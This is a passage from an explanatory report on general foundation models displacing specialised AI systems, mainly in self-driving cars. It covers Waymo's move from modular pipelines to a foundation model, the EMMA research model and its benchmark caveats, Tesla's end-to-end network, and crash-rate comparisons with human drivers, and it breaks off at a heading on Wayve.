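# General foundation models displacing task-specific systems in driving, medicine and forecasting

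## Specialised systems, foundation models and the claim that narrow AI is enough

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, a useful system did one job. Engineers built one program to find pedestrians in camera images, another to grade photographs of the retina and another to predict tomorrow's temperature, and little of the work on one carried over to the next. Since about 2018, developers have increasingly started from a single large model, trained on a wide range of data, and adapted it to many jobs. The change began with language and has since reached driving, medicine and forecasting. It also matters to a dispute about AI policy, because some prominent critics of the race to build general AI argue that specialised systems can supply nearly everything people want from AI.

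### Systems built for one task

A task-specific system is designed and trained for a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "narrow AI" for roughly the same thing, a system for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. When a job is too large for one such system, engineers chain several into a modular pipeline, in which each separately built component passes a fixed kind of output to the next.

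Around 2020, a self-driving car usually ran on a pipeline of separate modules. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) called this modular design the conventional approach. It gave the early example of Stanley, which won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles with software made up of about thirty modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) described the usual sequence, which starts with readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). A localisation module matches these readings against a stored map to work out where the car is. A perception module detects nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts where each will be over the next several seconds. A planning module then picks a path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

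When such a car makes a mistake, engineers can inspect each module's output to find the one at fault. The weakness of the design is that information is lost between modules. Perception modules commonly reduce every moving object to a three-dimensional bounding box, and later modules cannot recover anything the box leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down; on a motorway, sudden braking may be the greater danger. For the car to handle both situations correctly, the perception engineers must include "ball" among the detectable objects, and the control engineers must assign balls a different penalty in each setting. Roadworks, accidents ahead, other drivers' errors and countless other situations need the same treatment.

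IDx-DR, a typical standalone product in medicine, detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the back of the eye, and the software sorts the images into four grades (none, mild, moderate or severe), as *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes. The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre. The software caught 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). Both figures beat targets that the investigators had set in advance, and in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. According to *Artificial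 intelligence in retinal care*, no physician reviews the images at the point of care, but the result is a decision about referral to a specialist, not a final diagnosis. The four grades also don't cover any other disease that might show in the same photograph.

Weather forecasting also used a pipeline, but with little machine learning. Around 2020, a national weather service would first estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations with its previous short-range forecast. A supercomputer then used the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate, step by step, how the atmosphere would change in each cell of a global grid. Finally, statistical formulas fitted to past errors corrected the result for particular places. Businesses that needed forecasts of sales or electricity demand often fitted a separate statistical model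 to each series of numbers.

Forecasts of elections, wars and other world events came mostly from people, and a website or research team might average their probabilities. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes. For N yes-or-no questions it is (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

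### How developers build and adapt foundation models

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common base for many task-specific models.

Pretraining produces the base model. Developers gather a very large body of text, images or other data, hide a piece of each example and train the model to fill it in. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the hidden piece was a word in the middle of a sentence; for the GPT models it is the next word. When the model guesses wrong, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden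 word is itself the answer. Earlier pretraining relied on pictures that people had labelled by hand, and the cost of that labelling had held it back. A model that guesses well across billions of sentences has learned grammar, facts and regularities that help with many other tasks.

Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Adapting it takes far less computation. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples from a particular task; Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes no further training is necessary. Bommasani and colleagues noted that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters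 (the weights and similar numbers adjusted during training), could do a passable job on many tasks given only a plain-language description of the task. So a general model can start to compete with a specialised product before anyone has adapted it to the field.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text or other tokens, the small units that such models divide data into. Given a chest X-ray and a written question, it returns a written answer. A vision-language-action model returns motor commands instead, so it can be used in a robot or a car.

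End-to-end training is a separate idea, in which the whole model learns from errors in its final output. In a modular pipeline, by contrast, engineers train the perception module to draw accurate boxes around all objects, although nearby moving ones matter most to a driver. An end-to-end model takes raw input and produces the final output, such as a path for the car. The training algorithm compares that path with a target, such as the path a human driver took, and adjusts every part of the model to reduce the error. The model can then use cues that no engineer listed. At night, for example, the headlights of a hidden car may reflect off other objects, and a list of bounding boxes would not include the reflection. However, engineers find it much harder to trace an end-to-end model's mistakes to their causes.

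An end-to-end driving model can still contain distinct internal steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many influential systems build maps, object lists and predictions internally; they count as end-to-end because their developers train and judge all of that by the final plan. End-to-end systems are also not necessarily foundation models, because they can be trained for a single task. In 2016, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia showed that a neural network trained end-to-end only to steer could learn to do so from camera images alone.

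Scaffolds can also obscure where a system's ability comes from. A scaffold is the program around a model that supplies prompts, tools, searches and repeated attempts without changing the model's weights. In forecasting, it might search the news, put the same question to the model ten times and average the answers. If the result beats an older system, some of the credit belongs to the search and the averaging.

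The other technique is distillation. Developers run a large "teacher" model on many inputs, record its outputs and train a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. The student needs less computing power and runs faster, which matters on a computer inside a car. A small, specialised model may therefore owe its skill to a large general one. The teacher's advantage can also be better information rather than size. Guan and colleagues describe a driving method in which the teacher has access to the true state of the scene, while the student must match its driving from camera images.

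### Three meanings of "general"

People call an AI system "general" for at least three different reasons, and much of the confusion about narrow and general AI comes from mixing them up.

The breadth of a model's training data, meaning the range of subjects, situations and kinds of data it covers, is hard to define precisely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for overseeing the most capable models, suggests that data are broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large crawl of the web meets that definition, unlike a weather archive.

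Breadth of tasks is the range of jobs a system can do competently with little or no further adaptation. It is a property of the finished system, and broad training does not guarantee it. For example, a company can fine-tune a model pretrained on most of the web into a product that only grades retinal photographs.

Agency is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions towards goals without step-by-step human direction. General agency is agency across many kinds of goals and surroundings. A system with high general agency could take on an unfamiliar project, plan the work, use the tools it needed and carry on when something went wrong.

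A driverless taxi has a lot of agency, since it makes a long series of decisions on each trip without a driver, but all of them concern driving. A chatbot that answers questions about tax law and chemistry has broad training and does many tasks, but it only returns text. The same model becomes what Bengio and colleagues call an AI agent when it is placed in a scaffold with a web browser, a memory and a goal, so agency depends on the surrounding program as well as on the model's weights.

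Breadth of training data also separates two kinds of foundation model. Developers train general-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, on many subjects and sell them for any use. They train domain foundation models broadly within one field, such as driving, weather or pathology. The "large driving models" that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe are domain models. Developers first train them to copy human drivers, using recordings from large fleets of cars, then improve them by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, and distil them before deploying them to the fleet. If a model of this kind replaces a modular pipeline, it shows that broad training on driving works better than separate hand-designed parts. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a car also benefits from a model trained on subjects unrelated to driving.

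### The sufficiency argument

The sufficiency argument holds that general AI need not be built because narrow AI already delivers, or can deliver, what people want from AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*, he said that "tool AI" aimed at problems such as disease and climate change could give people an inspiring future, and he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, makes the argument at more length in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025 version). He writes that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech, model scientific data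 or play games, are far narrower than chatbots and superhuman at what they do. He would give experts in medicine and physics better tools instead of replacing them, and he concludes that such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". Both men still held this view in 2026. Tegmark told TIME in *Max Tegmark* (2026) that there is vast support for "useful tools we're still in charge of", and Aguirre defended purpose-built tools in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released in May 2026.

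The key terms in this argument have no settled meanings. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, by Aguirre, defines full AGI as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Tegmark set a lower bar in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, where AGI need only match a well-educated human at everything. Tool AI is a broader category than narrow AI. Aguirre's definition includes both narrow systems and general-purpose AI at a human-competitive level, provided that people keep guaranteed control, and he would allow a general system that answers questions but does not act. Both men also treat generality and autonomy as separate properties. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Tegmark, lists domain intelligence, generality and autonomy as three "superpowers", and puts self-driving cars among the tools that have only one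 or two. Neither man lists breadth of training data, which is what has changed most in these fields recently.

Definitions differ on whether domain foundation models count as narrow AI. Aguirre's table of definitions lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as an example of narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues classify its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact. Anyone crediting a success to narrow or general AI therefore needs to state which definition they are using.

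Four questions keep these distinctions in view when a new model takes over from an old system:

1. What did developers pretrain the model on? The answer may be one field's data, most of the public web, or both in sequence, and for a distilled model it has to include the teacher's data.
2. What did it replace? A new model may take the place of one module, a whole pipeline, a rival model tuned for the field, or a person's judgement.
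3. What stayed specialised? Sensors, maps, fine-tuning data, scaffolds and safety checks can all remain specific to the task after the central model has become general.
4. How much does it act on its own? A model may return a number for a person to weigh, choose the next test for a patient, or drive a car through traffic with nobody at the wheel.

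## Waymo: from separate modules to one driving model

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis under Google's parent company, Alphabet. It moved over several years from a modular pipeline to a foundation model trained end-to-end. Waymo has also published a research model built almost entirely on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and this work provides some evidence of how much general pretraining and driving data each contribute.

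### The older pipeline and its errors

Waymo's early software followed the usual sequence of localisation, perception, prediction and planning, and each step could contain several smaller models. Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* mentions separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and telling when a light turns green.

Such a chain loses information between modules and also passes errors along. If the perception module wrongly labels a van as parked, the prediction module forecasts no movement and the planner may steer across the van's path. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) attribute both problems to training the modules separately.

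One of Waymo's recalls involved an error of this type. In February 2024 it recalled 444 vehicles after two minor collisions in Arizona, because the software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. A planner that relies on a wrong forecast can choose a path through space the towed vehicle is about to occupy.

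Learned models replaced individual modules before they replaced the whole driving system. MotionLM, a Waymo prediction model from 2023, represents the paths of road users as sequences of small movements and predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, reports that models of this kind improve with size and data, as language models do. But MotionLM shares only its architecture with language models, since it was trained on traffic data.

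### EMMA: driving as question answering

Hwang, Xu and colleagues went much further in *EMMA* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), testing whether a general-purpose model could do the work of the whole pipeline. Their driving model is based on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Gemini.

EMMA receives video from cameras around the car, a command from the navigation system such as "turn left", and the car's own recent positions. It uses no lidar, radar or detailed map. All inputs except the video are ordinary text, as are all outputs. In one example, the prompt lists the car's past positions, speeds and accelerations as decimal numbers, and EMMA returns its path over the next five seconds as 25 pairs of coordinates, from (0.83, 0.01) to (31.83, 0.22). Each pair gives metres ahead and metres to the side. Other software turns these points into steering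 and acceleration.

In the paper's notation, O = G(T, V): the Gemini model G takes text T and images V and returns text O. It generates the answer one token at a time, with probability

P(O | T, V) = ∏ P(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, T, V),

which is the same procedure that Gemini uses to write prose. Hwang and colleagues could have added special tokens for positions, as MotionLM does. They chose plain decimal numbers, although these take more tokens, so that every task could reuse as much of Gemini's pretraining as possible.

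The only label needed to fine-tune EMMA for planning is where the car actually went next. With a different prompt, EMMA can detect objects in 3D, writing out each one's position, dimensions, heading and class. It can also be prompted to identify the drivable lanes ahead or to determine whether something has temporarily blocked the road.

The team also trained a version that writes out its reasoning before the path. The reasoning covers the scene, the positions and behaviour of the important objects, and a decision such as "keep speed". On Waymo's internal data this improved planning by 6.7%. Describing the scene added nothing by itself, while stating the decision added 3.0%. Specialised perception and prediction models still produced part of the training data for this reasoning.

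The main planning comparison followed the settings of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,000 real driving scenes. Error was the distance between the car's predicted position five seconds ahead and the position the human-driven car actually reached. Two specialised Waymo models, MotionLM and Wayformer, had errors of 0.696 and 0.628 metres. EMMA's error was 0.681, better than MotionLM's but worse than Wayformer's. EMMA+, a version pretrained further on 24 million internal driving scenarios, reached 0.610, and adding written reasoning reduced this to 0.543, 13.5% lower than Wayformer's error. EMMA received less information than MotionLM, whose inputs included object tracks and road maps that relied heavily on lidar and human labelling. However, it needed Waymo's internal driving data to clearly outperform both models at five seconds.

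In camera-based 3D detection, EMMA+ had 16.3% higher precision for vehicles than earlier leading methods such as BEVFormer at the same recall, meaning that fewer of its detections were false when it found the same share of real vehicles. For pedestrians, it was only comparable to a specialised detector. Its advantage also shrank with distance, which the team attributes to lower-resolution images.

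Training EMMA on planning, detection and lane mapping together improved detection by 5.5% (standard deviation 1.1 points) and lane mapping by 2.4% (0.8 points) over single-task models. Planning improved by 1.4%, but the standard deviation was 2.8 points, so it is unclear whether joint training helped with planning.

Hwang and colleagues list several obstacles to using EMMA in a car:

- It processes at most four frames, which is too few for events that unfold over a longer time.
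- It cannot take lidar or radar input, because the general models it builds on do not normally include these sensors.
- Its path need not agree with the objects and lanes it reports, or with its written reasons, so those outputs cannot fully verify the path.
- It needs more computation than conventional models. A version optimised for speed, without written reasoning, produced three outputs per second.

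### The network without cameras

EMMA's best-known result is its score on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The planning test is open-loop, which means researchers replay a recorded drive, have the model plan a path and measure how far it lies from the one the human driver took. The car in the recording doesn't follow the model's path, so the model's errors don't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, and a small error changes the situation it faces next.

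Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu showed that open-loop scores can be a poor measure of driving ability. They built a small network that took no camera or lidar input, only 21 numbers giving the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Following common practice, they derived the command from the recording, so "turn left" meant that the car moved more than two metres left over the next three seconds. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, the most accurate camera-based planner in their comparison. VAD had slightly fewer collisions (0.14% against 0.19%), a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819.

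In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that the car's past path gave the network too much help, since a human driver had produced it. They removed it, and the resulting model, Ego-MLP, still had an error of only 0.35 metres, mainly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing at the present speed is nearly always right. When the team gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, yet its planned paths barely changed. When they told it the car was travelling at 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd.

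The cameras did help in a way that the usual measures missed. Li and colleagues counted how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. Ego-MLP's did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.72% for UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner. Zhai and colleagues called their own network an "impractical toy". *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied traffic, supports that description, reporting a success rate of just 1% for the camera-free network in closed-loop tests. The network also had the largest open-loop error on that benchmark, so open-loop tests can be informative when the scenes are hard enough.

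EMMA's nuScenes scores look much less impressive beside these baselines:

| Model | Camera images | Past path | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at current speed | No | No | 0.83 |
| Ego-MLP | No | No | 0.35 |
| Zhai and colleagues' original network | No | Yes | 0.29 |
| EMMA, random starting weights | Yes | Yes | 0.37 |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini | Yes | Yes | 0.32 |
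| EMMA+, with internal driving data | Yes | Yes | 0.29 |

Hwang and colleagues claimed the best result on the benchmark, but they compared EMMA+ with Ego-MLP and not with the original network, which matched EMMA+'s average error without using a camera. EMMA also receives the car's past path, so the original network is arguably the fairer comparison. The two rows for EMMA with and without Gemini's pretrained weights show that the weights reduced the error by five centimetres, but not whether they helped EMMA understand the scene or simply continue a series of numbers.

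The comparison with MotionLM and Wayformer is better evidence because it covers a five-second horizon and uses strong specialised models as baselines. But it is also open-loop, and it includes no network that runs without camera input. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating the past path solves many nuScenes scenes, and that a proper closed-loop test would need resource-intensive simulation of the camera images.

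### The system in the taxis

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described the design of the company's commercial system. The system centres on the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three main parts.

The sensor fusion encoder handles fast reactions. It combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and produces a list of objects and a set of embeddings. Embeddings are strings of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training, and unlike the bounding boxes of older pipelines, they can carry details that engineers didn't define in advance. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

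The driving VLM works alongside it and handles scenes that need interpretation. Waymo trained the VLM using Gemini and fine-tuned it on camera data and driving tasks. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lane beside it may be physically clear. A system that only measured free space could drive past. The VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

Both encoders feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and generates possible paths for the car. Training uses errors in the decoder's output to adjust the encoders as well, so the model is end-to-end despite its distinct parts. The model also keeps readable outputs, such as objects and lanes, alongside the embeddings. Engineers can compare those outputs with a known scene, which they could not do with embeddings alone.

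Waymo then adapts this model to three jobs, each with a large teacher model that is too big or too costly to run at scale:

1. The Driver chooses the car's actions. Waymo distils the teacher into a smaller student with a similar structure, which can run in the vehicle in real time.
2. The Simulator creates traffic and sensor readings for training and testing. Engineers can take a real scene and change the weather or time of day with a text prompt. Its students are cheap enough to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.
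3. The Critic assesses driving. Its students search through driving logs for poor or unusual behaviour.

The Driver, Simulator and Critic work together in two loops. In the first, Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator using reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises its actions. In the second, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads. Waymo generates a better alternative for each case, trains the Driver on it, tests the change in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. Most of the data now comes from the taxis, because Waymo's driverless mileage far exceeds the manual driving it once relied on.

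A separate validation layer in the car checks every path that the Driver proposes. According to Waymo's August 2026 post, it tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer combines handwritten rules with AI techniques, including reinforcement learning. It is independent of the model that proposed the path, whereas EMMA's written explanations come from the same model that plans the path.

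### Waymo's case for large models and against a single one

The August 2026 post supports both sides of the argument about general and specialised systems. Waymo writes that "fewer, larger models are better" because a large collection of small modules becomes impossible to maintain, and a big model can learn from the data which details matter. But it calls the replacements "specialized foundation models", which are domain foundation models in the terms used here.

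Waymo uses VLMs to give the Driver "hints". It finds them good at reasoning about a scene, such as a police officer directing traffic with hand signals after a collision, but too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging positions in space. Hwang and colleagues found much the same weaknesses in EMMA. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA's makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for safe, full autonomy at scale.

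Waymo objects to "pure" end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns raw pixels into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily trace such a network's mistakes or prove in advance that it is safe. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said the company had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo did not publish test results to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are betting on simpler designs. Dragomir Anguelov, a research leader at Waymo, was more tentative about the number of components in March 2025. He said that a few large ones worked best, but that there was "no consensus yet if it should be one component".

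Gemini's general pretraining enters Waymo's system through the driving VLM, and it can influence the other parts when Waymo trains them together and distils them. Waymo mentions no general pretraining for the sensor fusion encoder, and Gemini could not have supplied the encoder's ability to interpret lidar and radar if general models normally lack those inputs. The decoder's predictions, the reinforcement learning and the Critic's feedback all concern driving. Most of what replaced the old modules therefore seems to come from broad training on driving, with Gemini helping in rare scenes that require knowledge of the wider world. Waymo has not published a test of the production system without the VLM, so nobody outside the company can say how much that help improves safety.

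### The safety record

Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

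The human figures come from police reports and official mileage data. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, but does not adjust the rates for the other two outcomes.

The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. The published numbers imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction, using the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates and treating the human rate as known. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths.

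An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This excluded the trivial contacts that driverless companies had to report but human drivers usually do not. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met the test or might have. Its rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence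 interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Waymo's rate for all crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though the sample was small. Too few crashes involved cyclists to draw a conclusion about them. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers injury rates because fewer people are exposed. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier benchmark to beat than a careful, sober driver.

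These results are strong evidence that Waymo's whole service crashes less than human drivers do on comparable streets. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of changing from modules to a foundation model. The hub pools every software version since driverless service began, and Teoh and colleagues' data end a year before Waymo described the present design. Neither source compares the old system with the new one on the same roads.

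Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the software fix had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board had opened its own investigation into the problem earlier in the year, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports.

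Both agencies are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under six before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder.

Two more recalls involved unusual road conditions, where Waymo expects a VLM to be most useful. In spring 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for floodwater on faster roads but fail to stop (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). It then recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in at least 13 incidents (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*). Waymo first responded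 to both problems by restricting where and when the cars could drive. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after the flood, and it took the cars off freeways while engineers worked on the construction-zone problem.

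## Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia: end-to-end driving and the value of language pretraining

Tesla and Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, have chosen a simpler design than Waymo's. A single network does most of the processing between the sensors and the steering. Waymo objects that such a network is too hard to check. Nvidia, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, has taken a different approach with Alpamayo, a family of models that write out a reason for each manoeuvre before they produce a path. Waymo's use of Gemini left open whether a car drives better because its model has learned from text and pictures unrelated to driving, and Alpamayo raises the same question.

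### Tesla's switch from rules to imitation

For years, Tesla used neural networks to recognise lanes and objects while programmers still wrote much of the planning code by hand. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in a talk covered by Understanding AI that the modular design was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, if a large puddle covers most of the lane, a driver can go through it or swing briefly into the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on how deep the water looks, how far ahead the road is clear and whether anyone is standing beside the puddle, and a programmer would have to assign a number to each of these factors.

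Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, removed most of that code. According to its release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. The network learns by imitating the human drivers in those clips, so nobody has to label objects such as puddles by hand.

A model trained to imitate human drivers can compound its own mistakes, a weakness that Ross and Bagnell described formally in 2010. Suppose the model departs from the human's choice with probability ε at each step while it is on the human's path. One mistake can put the car in a position a good driver would not have reached, where the model has no example to copy, so the total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT² instead of εT. Over 100 steps, the worst case is 100 times as large as it would be with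 linear growth. Developers therefore also train these models in simulators, where a model's errors affect the situations it faces next.

Tesla's network replaced a pipeline, but the training described in its release notes uses only driving data. By itself, the switch is evidence for learning from large amounts of driving data and provides little evidence about the value of general knowledge. Tesla is still pursuing scale, and version 15 will have roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

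### Tesla's driverless miles and crashes

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The company began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. It started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July (The Standard, *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*, 2026). The Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service in September. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still require a person in the car.

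The crash figures come from several sources that count different things. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) covers the months when the robotaxis had monitors aboard. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of the company, counts the crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. *Robotaxi Tesla* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) summarises the safety figures that Tesla itself published in October 2026.

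| Period | Person in the car | Miles | Outcome | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025 | Safety monitor | About 500,000 | 9 reported crashes | Jacobs |
| 22 January to September 2026 | None | Nearly 2 million | 24 reported crashes | Motorhead |
| 22 January to 18 October 2026 | None | 3.1 million | No injuries or airbag deployments | Tesla, via TecnoAndroid |

The first two rows work out to one crash per 55,000 miles and about one per 80,000. Jacobs compares the earlier figure with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because Tesla's count includes trivial contacts like those Teoh and colleagues removed before comparing Waymo with human drivers. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found that across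 all 43 reports on the taxi service, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Some of the crashes were plainly someone else's fault, such as one in which a pickup truck ran into the back of a stationary Cybercab.

Tesla's own comparison looks much better. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over the same 3.1 million miles. A count of zero is compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying average of up to 3.7. If Tesla's benchmark is right, its cars have at least 59% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the reduction in airbag deployments could be as small as 10%.

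Tesla's figure of zero is disputed. Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September in which someone went to hospital, and nobody has publicly reconciled that with Tesla's figure. One injury would lower the minimum reduction from 59% to 39%. The human benchmark also needs to match the conditions in which Tesla's taxis drove. They kept to city streets, and two thirds of their miles were in Austin. They also did not run all night, so they missed at least some of the hours when drunk drivers raise the human average. According to Teslarati, they stopped at 10 p.m. in early September, although they had run until 2 a.m. for much of the previous year.

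Tesla has since announced a far larger total of 10 million autonomous miles by 2 December 2026. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included miles driven with a supervisor. The October figure is still the latest with a clear definition, and it is about a ninetieth of the mileage used to calculate Waymo's safety record.

Tesla's taxis are also not always driverless, because remote operators can steer, brake and accelerate them. Remote staff at other services usually only advise the software. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator sped up and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Motorhead counts five crashes with a remote driver in control, three of them since January 2026. In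 four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, include no such case. Elluswamy told analysts in October that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

### Wayve: one model for many cities and cars

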